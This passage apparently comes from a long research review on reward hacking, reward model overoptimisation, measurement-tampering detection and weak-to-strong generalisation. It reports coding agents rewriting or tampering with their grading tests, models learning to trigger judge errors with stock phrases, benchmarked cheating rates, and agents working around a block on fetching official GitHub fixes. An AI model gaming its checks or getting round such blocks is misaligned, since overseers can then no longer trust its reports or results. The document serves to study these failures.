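The best method scored an AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best method closed about 75% of the gap between them. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89%. Even when the models' output was false, a probe trained on easy cases could recover much of the truth from their activations.

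Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output and repeated Bob's errors. The consistency method rarely followed Bob, but it was less accurate. It covered 54% of the distance when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, which was how its inventors meant it to be used.

These results are good evidence for part of the optimistic view, but the set-up probably makes the truth easier to find than it would be in the vault. The models had learned about the world from a great deal of text before a short round of training taught them Bob's errors, which follow crude rules. A model that had learned to predict human judgement throughout its training might represent that judgement as prominently as the facts. The researchers did check whether the result depended on adjusting only a small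 number of added parameters. Retraining all the parameters lowered the average over all methods only slightly, from 56% to 53%.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond thought experiment into a programming problem. A short Python program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. A "robber" and a "protector" then run commands, and three measurements check the greatest hardness of any item in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, because a hard rock remains and other commands have overwritten the shine check and the description.

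A detector has to rank cases where the diamond is really present above such fakes. It can learn from a trusted set of simple programs that involve no tampering, and from a larger untrusted set that includes the measurements but not whether the diamond is really there. Roger and colleagues built three more datasets with the same structure.

| Dataset | Measurements | What they stand for | Outcome |
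|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | hardness, shine, description | the diamond is in the vault | four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | an auditor's three inspections | an AI really made its profit target | the best method helped but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | three features of a rewritten text | the text met a certain condition | the best method helped but was far from perfect |
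| Function correctness | results of test cases | the program is correct | no method closed much of the gap |

The "gap" is how far a method falls short of a detector trained on the true answers. The paper's text and summary table differ on how much of this gap remained for the diamond.

One of the more successful methods uses failed attempts at tampering. When a robber fools two checks but not the third, the measurements disagree, which shows that something is wrong even if nobody knows what. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise these disagreements, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. The disagreements stand in for the conflict cases that people cannot label. The method works only if there are several measurements and some attempts at tampering fail.

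The results on the stories are evidence against the idea that training on easy cases is enough. Probes trained only on trusted stories, where every measurement was accurate, did worse than chance: they ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. They had learned something other than whether the AI made its profit. But the stories are artificial, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "truth", and no model in any of the four datasets had learned to tamper.

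### Weak teachers and strong students

Detecting tampering is a special case of the problem of training a model more capable than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They then measured how far the larger model's accuracy rose from the small model's level towards the level it reached when trained on correct labels.

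Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained by a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically covered half the distance. On chess puzzles, students did well only when the teacher was not much weaker, and larger students of the same teacher covered less of the distance. Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, covering only about 10% of the distance. Reward models are trained to do this task, and the human raters who label their training data also make errors.

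The students did copy their teachers' mistakes, and often agreed with their teachers more than the teachers agreed with the correct labels. When the teacher was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have let students cover an extra 15 percentage points of the distance, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis in which too much training also makes a strong model fit its teacher's errors.

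However, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though the training signal rewarded copying and the larger students had more capacity to do it. The optimistic view predicts this trend. The result also shows that real training can be far from the conditions of Friedl and colleagues' theorem, under which a model that earned the highest possible score would have copied every predictable mistake. Burns and colleagues expect that the students would have copied their teachers perfectly if they had been trained on unlimited data.

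They also explain why the result may not carry over to human teachers. A language model has had little reason to learn what mistakes a smaller model makes, so those mistakes may be hard for it to imitate. But it is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a future model will probably represent human errors well. The experiment may therefore have made the human simulator harder to learn than it would be in practice. The models had also been trained on text by people who could do the language tasks well, which may have made the right answers easier to draw out than knowledge that no person has.

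*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to represent its evaluators. During training, the model receives information about the quality of the evaluation, which varies. After training, people ask for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. But no ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the labels may fit both a model that reports what it knows and one that predicts what a slightly better-informed person would believe.

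## Experiments and incidents with learned reward models

A language model may write millions of answers during training, too many for people to judge. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rest. Its scores are then used to train the language model. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, training pushes the language model towards answers that score well because of that shortcut.

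### From comparisons to a training signal

A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model reads the prompt with each answer and gives that answer a score, R. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Training a reward model lowers the logistic loss on the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's score. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88 that the chosen answer is preferred. If people usually prefer the longer answer, the model can fit most of the comparisons by scoring answers on length. Length and quality conflict in the pairs where the shorter answer is better.

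The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of

log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

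A simpler method leaves the language model unchanged. It samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000. (Later work, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), treats this formula as an upper bound.)

The cow and camel classifier sorts existing photographs, whereas a reward model scores answers from a language model that is being trained to raise those scores. Long, padded answers may be rare in the comparisons used to train the reward model, but if they score well, the language model learns to write them. Cases where the proxy conflicts with the intended objective then become more common as training continues.

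### Why a low average error is not enough

Testing a reward model on held-out answers can miss errors that optimisation would exploit. Suppose the starting model writes a certain useless answer once in a million attempts. Its true value is 0, but the reward model scores it 2. All other answers have true values between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The average error on the starting model's answers is 0.000002. Best-of-1,000 sampling would select the useless answer about 0.1% of the time, and best-of-1,000,000 sampling would select it about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning that fully maximised the score would produce it every time.

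A low average error before training guarantees a fairly low one afterward if the language model can change only a little. If training makes no answer more than c times as likely as before, the average error can grow by at most a factor of c. With c = 1,000, it stays below 0.002 in this example. A limit on KL divergence is looser because it applies to an average over answers rather than to each answer. A model could write the useless answer half the time at a KL divergence of 6.2, only slightly more than that of best-of-1,000 sampling.

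### Gao and colleagues' curves

Measuring performance on the true goal during optimisation takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of people. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

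The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They fitted two curves to the gain in gold score as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α controls the early rise, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
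| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers. Whatever the values of α and β, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

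Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score could rise further before it fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this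 result may depend on their settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing them. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

An independent, normally distributed error would not make the gold score fall, so the decline must have another cause, such as a heavy-tailed error or one that depends on the kind of answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal failure, because optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the comparisons.

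The gold model is a questionable substitute for people. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, an answer about a tornado highest among 100, and one about a pothole highest among 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

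### Later work on the curves

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise. Suppose the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A perfect judge choosing the best of n answers gains about σ√(2 log n), and the KL divergence K is roughly log n. The gain is therefore about

σ√(2K)

This gain is proportional to d, like the first part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their model, no method can achieve a larger gain for a given K.

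The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted worse for larger proxies. If the peak were simply proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

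Their limit flattens as K grows, which explains why the gain stops but not why the gold score then falls. They also tested only best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers.

Other studies have found the same rise and fall in different settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

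Fresh comparisons may postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided a run of length d into k equal stages and trained a new reward model for each. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, the gold score would be higher by

βd log k

The calculation must fail for large k, since it predicts unlimited gains. The same survey describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the last.

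The curve does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy scoring every answer exactly one point too high is inaccurate but does no harm in best-of-n sampling, because it still ranks answers perfectly. Sources differ on what Khalaf and colleagues proved. The survey says they proved the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, while *Optimizing the Score* says their result allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions.

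*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a possible case of early decline. The true accuracy of a model trained to answer legal questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while its proxy reward rose. These checks used only 84 questions, but in a larger comparison on 320 questions, training lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. The answers also became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

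### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). They grouped answers of similar length and calculated how much the reward rose within each group. Any remaining gain came from the shift towards longer answers.

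| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from after training were similar in length to those from before it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

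The last two rows show how often simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. For the bottom row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length, which worked about as well. The judges' possible preference for long answers cannot fully explain this result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than training on length did, but the judges preferred that text only 48% of the time. Training on length must therefore have changed something else the judges liked.

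The reward models had learned from their data to prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, their scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little about quality apart from length. However, another change to the training data halved the correlation without lowering accuracy.

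A longer answer may contain more useful information, so length, like the background in an ordinary photograph, predicts the right label for partly legitimate reasons. But Gao and colleagues had also noticed models writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

More recent work has found other superficial preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a model was trained using a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

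### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They consider rewards that mark an answer as right or wrong, whether the marker is a program or a trained model. If errors occur at random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

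A false positive is a wrong answer marked right, and a false negative is a right answer marked wrong. When a checker reverses its verdict at random 40% of the time, J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, is 0.2, and right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. In one study in the survey, a model trained with 40% of questions marked in reverse reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. This tolerance varies between models, and a different one collapsed when 30% of questions were marked in reverse.

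A much rarer error can do more damage if the model being trained can learn to trigger it. Some language models that act as judges accept answers that contain only a typical opening phrase. When researchers trained a model against such a judge, 94% of the model's answers became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

In one experiment, researchers planted an error in the checker so that it accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a planted error worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because correct answers still earned more reward. Similar failures occur when coding agents tamper with the tests that grade their work.

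### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless preference that reached the public. After the company released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

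The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which might have explained some of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. OpenAI does not specify whether a trained model computed this reward. Either way, the designers wanted playfulness, and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to score well.

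Training applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in answers given with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

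OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to a written instruction that Codex, its coding agent, should never talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless clearly relevant (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

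The account of where the habit began is persuasive, because the reward favoured the words even when the task was the same. The evidence for how it spread is weaker, because OpenAI does not describe training a comparison model without the reward or without the reused answers.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Improving a reward model's accuracy does not necessarily make it a better teacher. Accuracy here means the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so it does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Reinforcement learning does depend on this. Suppose a model can give only two answers, the first with probability p, and training adjusts one parameter that controls p through the usual logistic function. The gradient of the expected reward is

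p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same ranking as scores of 1 and 0, but the gradient is a hundredth as large.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, generalise this using reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary across answers the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

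1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Training can also be faster with an almost completely inaccurate reward model than with a perfectly accurate one. The proof of this second result uses a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every answer.

In their experiments, a strong reward model supplied the "true" reward. They trained proxies on different mixtures of comparisons and made one more signal by compressing the true scores without changing their order. All the signals were on a common scale.

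| Training signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on answers from a public collection | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed signal raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, so accuracy still mattered.

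Reward variance also depends on the language model. A reward model may separate the answers of one language model well and give nearly equal scores to those of another. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one language model to the next, so a single ranking of reward models is hard to rely on. Nearly equal scores are not a problem for best-of-n sampling, which uses only their order.

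### Random rewards that improve mathematics

If a checker marks answers by tossing a coin, J is zero and the reward contains no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with such a reward nevertheless improved the mathematics of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before the training.

| Rule for giving the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
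|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The answer is in the required format | 13.8 |

The same rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to more than 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, so it already had the ability before training.

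It is less clear why random rewards should favour the habit. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If rewards are random, the upward and downward pushes on any answer should cancel out on average. But GRPO also limits how much each token's probability can change at a time, for example to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching that limit, while one with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours what the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, the steady gain disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

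Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers to well-known test problems. One of Shao and colleagues' own results fits this. On a 2025 competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards unrelated to correctness changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, whereas random rewards had added 10.2 points on the 2024 competition. But Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems, so memorised answers cannot explain every case.

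In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Mao and colleagues reject the explanation based on GRPO's limit and argue that accurate models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could earn one by luck. To test whether this explanation was enough, they took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, when it had begun training on more selected material. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

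| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers cannot be the only cause. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities the model has but rarely uses.

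The 80% figure comes from the best run in that row. The average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs gained little, and picking out the best one required the correct answers, which the reward did not contain. Selection alone does not explain the gains, though. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and trained 32 random-reward runs from a starting accuracy of 20.5%. The best run reached 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run scored above 23% without that instruction.

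## Reward hacking and specification gaming: definitions and observed training runs

Most researchers call it reward hacking when a language model raises its score by mentioning goblins or padding its answers. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation overlap with reward hacking, and people often use the terms loosely. The differences matter because correcting the training signal helps in some of these cases but not in others.

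### The boat that never finished the race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

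Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind discuss the boat in *Specification gaming* (2020). They define specification gaming as behaviour that meets an objective as written without producing the outcome its designers wanted. In another of their examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In a third, a person watching through a camera judged whether a claw had grasped a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera.

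*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already described this as reward hacking, in which an easy solution scores highly on the objective but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess could close its eyes. A robot rewarded for using bleach, because thorough cleaning normally uses more of it, could pour bleach down the drain. Under these definitions, reward hacking and specification gaming mean nearly the same thing, and neither requires the agent to understand that it is cheating.

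### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues made the idea precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Their definition compares a proxy reward with the true reward in a fixed environment. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

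Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable in this sense. Suppose cleaning a bedroom and cleaning a kitchen are each worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 for a bedroom and 0.9 for a kitchen. A robot that cleans an average of one more bedroom and 1.05 fewer kitchens a day gains 0.055 on the proxy but loses 0.05 in true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Other unhackable proxies exist if the robot can choose from only a finite list of policies.

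The definition treats a loss of 0.05 the same as a disastrous one, and it does not address whether training would ever reach the worse policy. It also excludes the cow and camel classifier. If the proxy and the true reward are both 1 for a correct label, they are identical, so the proxy cannot be hackable. The classifier fails when the photographs change, and the definition applies only to a fixed environment.

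### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title as a separate name for failures like this. In one of its examples, an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it has a partner that always visits them in that order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers substitute a partner that goes in the wrong order, the agent follows that one too and receives penalties.

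The reward was correct throughout, but in training the agent had earned the same reward by following its partner as by visiting the spheres in order. It still moves around skilfully. The definition requires this competence to separate goal misgeneralisation from ordinary failures, such as not recognising a cow in fog.

### Sorting the cases

We can classify most of these cases by asking two questions. The first is whether the training signal gave high scores, on inputs seen in training, to behaviour the designers would have scored low. The second is whether the learner's own actions could lead it to situations where the signal was wrong.

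| | Learner's actions do not affect what it is scored on | Learner's actions do affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal right on the training inputs | Cow and camel classifier; pneumonia network | Agent that followed its partner |
| Signal wrong on some training inputs | Classifier trained on mislabelled camels; reporter trained by people whom tampering deceived | Boat; language model trained against a reward model; coding agent that alters its tests |

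Specification gaming covers the bottom row. Goal misgeneralisation covers the top row, if we accept that a classifier has a goal. In its narrow sense, "reward hacking" refers only to the bottom right cell.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, uses "reward hacking" for all four. Its report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines the term as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly. Rogero argues that reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning, only a measure that stands in for something else, citing the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals.

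The claim is correct on that definition, and the broad usage is reasonable because the same mismatch between a score and a goal underlies every cell. But it obscures two differences between the boat and the pneumonia network. First, fixing the score would have kept the boat on the course, whereas the network would have learned to use the hospital as a cue even with perfect labels, because pneumonia rates really did differ between hospitals. Second, the network could not get more X-rays that fit its shortcut, whereas the boat could spend more and more of its time in the lagoon, so a flaw that it rarely encountered early in training came to dominate its experience.

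The claim also holds regardless of the definition, because training without rewards can produce a model that games its tests. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments with documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. Training on them could make reward hacking more or less common.

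Reinforcement learning seems to increase cheating. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with a function that affected the evaluation. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The benchmark also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model. R1-Zero cheated much more on identical tasks. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but V3 also had supervised training that R1-Zero skipped, which may account for some of the gap.

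### When every attempt passes

Coding agents often earn a reward of 1 if their program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. GRPO, the training method used in the experiments with random rewards, usually scores each attempt in a group by

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

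Suppose four of eight attempts pass, one by solving the problem and three by a trick such as rewriting the tests. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every pass gets +1 and every failure gets −1. The real solution gets the same credit as each trick, so the three tricks together get three times as much.

| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
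|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

When all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, even if all eight used the trick.

This resembles a classifier whose loss is already low, but it is worse in one respect. A correctly labelled image of a cow on sand still pushes the classifier away from relying on the ground. Here the tests give the trick and the honest solution the same score, so the group contains no conflict case. A checker that could recognise the trick would change this immediately. If it failed seven attempts that used the trick and passed one honest attempt, the honest attempt would get an advantage of +2.65.

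The tricks can take over well before every attempt passes. Consider a very simple model with one adjustable parameter for each of three outcomes, trained by following the gradient of the average reward. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of training but not its path, if the groups are large.)

| Stage of training | Honest passes | Passes by the trick | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
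| Start | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Half of attempts pass | 8.5% | 41.5% | 50% |
| 99% of attempts pass | 2.5% | 96.5% | 1% |

Honest solutions end up rarer than they were at the start, even though every one of them earned the full reward. Both ways of passing initially replace failures, but the trick spreads faster because the model produces it more often, and eventually it replaces honest solutions too. If the starting shares of 5% and 15% were swapped, the honest method would end up ahead by the same margin. A real language model shares its parameters across everything it writes, so the exact figures mean little, but they illustrate how much can depend on which method is more common when training begins.

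### Where the true reward turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They ran experiments in many small simulated environments, using proxies that resembled the true reward to different degrees. In about a fifth of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, though this share depends on the environments and proxies they chose to generate.

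They explain this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves the policy towards higher proxy reward until it reaches a side, then along that side. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, the early movement increases both, but movement along the side may increase only the proxy reward.

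In a simplified example, a cleaning robot is scored only on rooms cleaned per hour and bottles of bleach used per hour. The true objective adds 1 for each room and subtracts 0.5 for each bottle, but the proxy adds the 0.5 instead of subtracting it. The robot can clean at most four rooms an hour.

| Point in training | Rooms | Bottles | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
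| Robot reaches the limit on rooms | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Later | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Until the robot reaches the limit, the fastest way to increase the proxy adds two rooms for every bottle of bleach, and the true reward rises. After that, only more bleach can increase the proxy, and each additional bottle does harm.

This leads to a rule for when to stop training. The directions of the proxy and the true reward are 53 degrees apart, so any movement within 37 degrees of the proxy's direction (90 minus 53) must improve the true reward. Sliding along the limit is movement 63 degrees from the proxy's direction, so training should stop when it reaches the limit. The rule's main attraction is that it does not require measuring the true reward, but it does require an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If that bound is too large, training will stop while the true reward could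 still improve. Nobody knows how to establish such a bound for a language model.

### Cheating during training

In training runs of large models, a successful cheat often seems to become more frequent, as expected from the arithmetic of group scoring. In its February 2026 report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, Alibaba's Qwen team plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified during training, with and without a block on reward hacking. In this benchmark, models repair faults in real software projects, and the official repair is often available on GitHub. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

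Rogero presents these curves as some evidence that training strengthens cheating when it works. The evidence is indirect because the curves show test scores, not how often the model cheated. The useful quantity is therefore the gap between the curves, though a block may also stop an agent from taking legitimate actions. Still, the workarounds are difficult to explain unless earlier training had made looking up the answer worthwhile.

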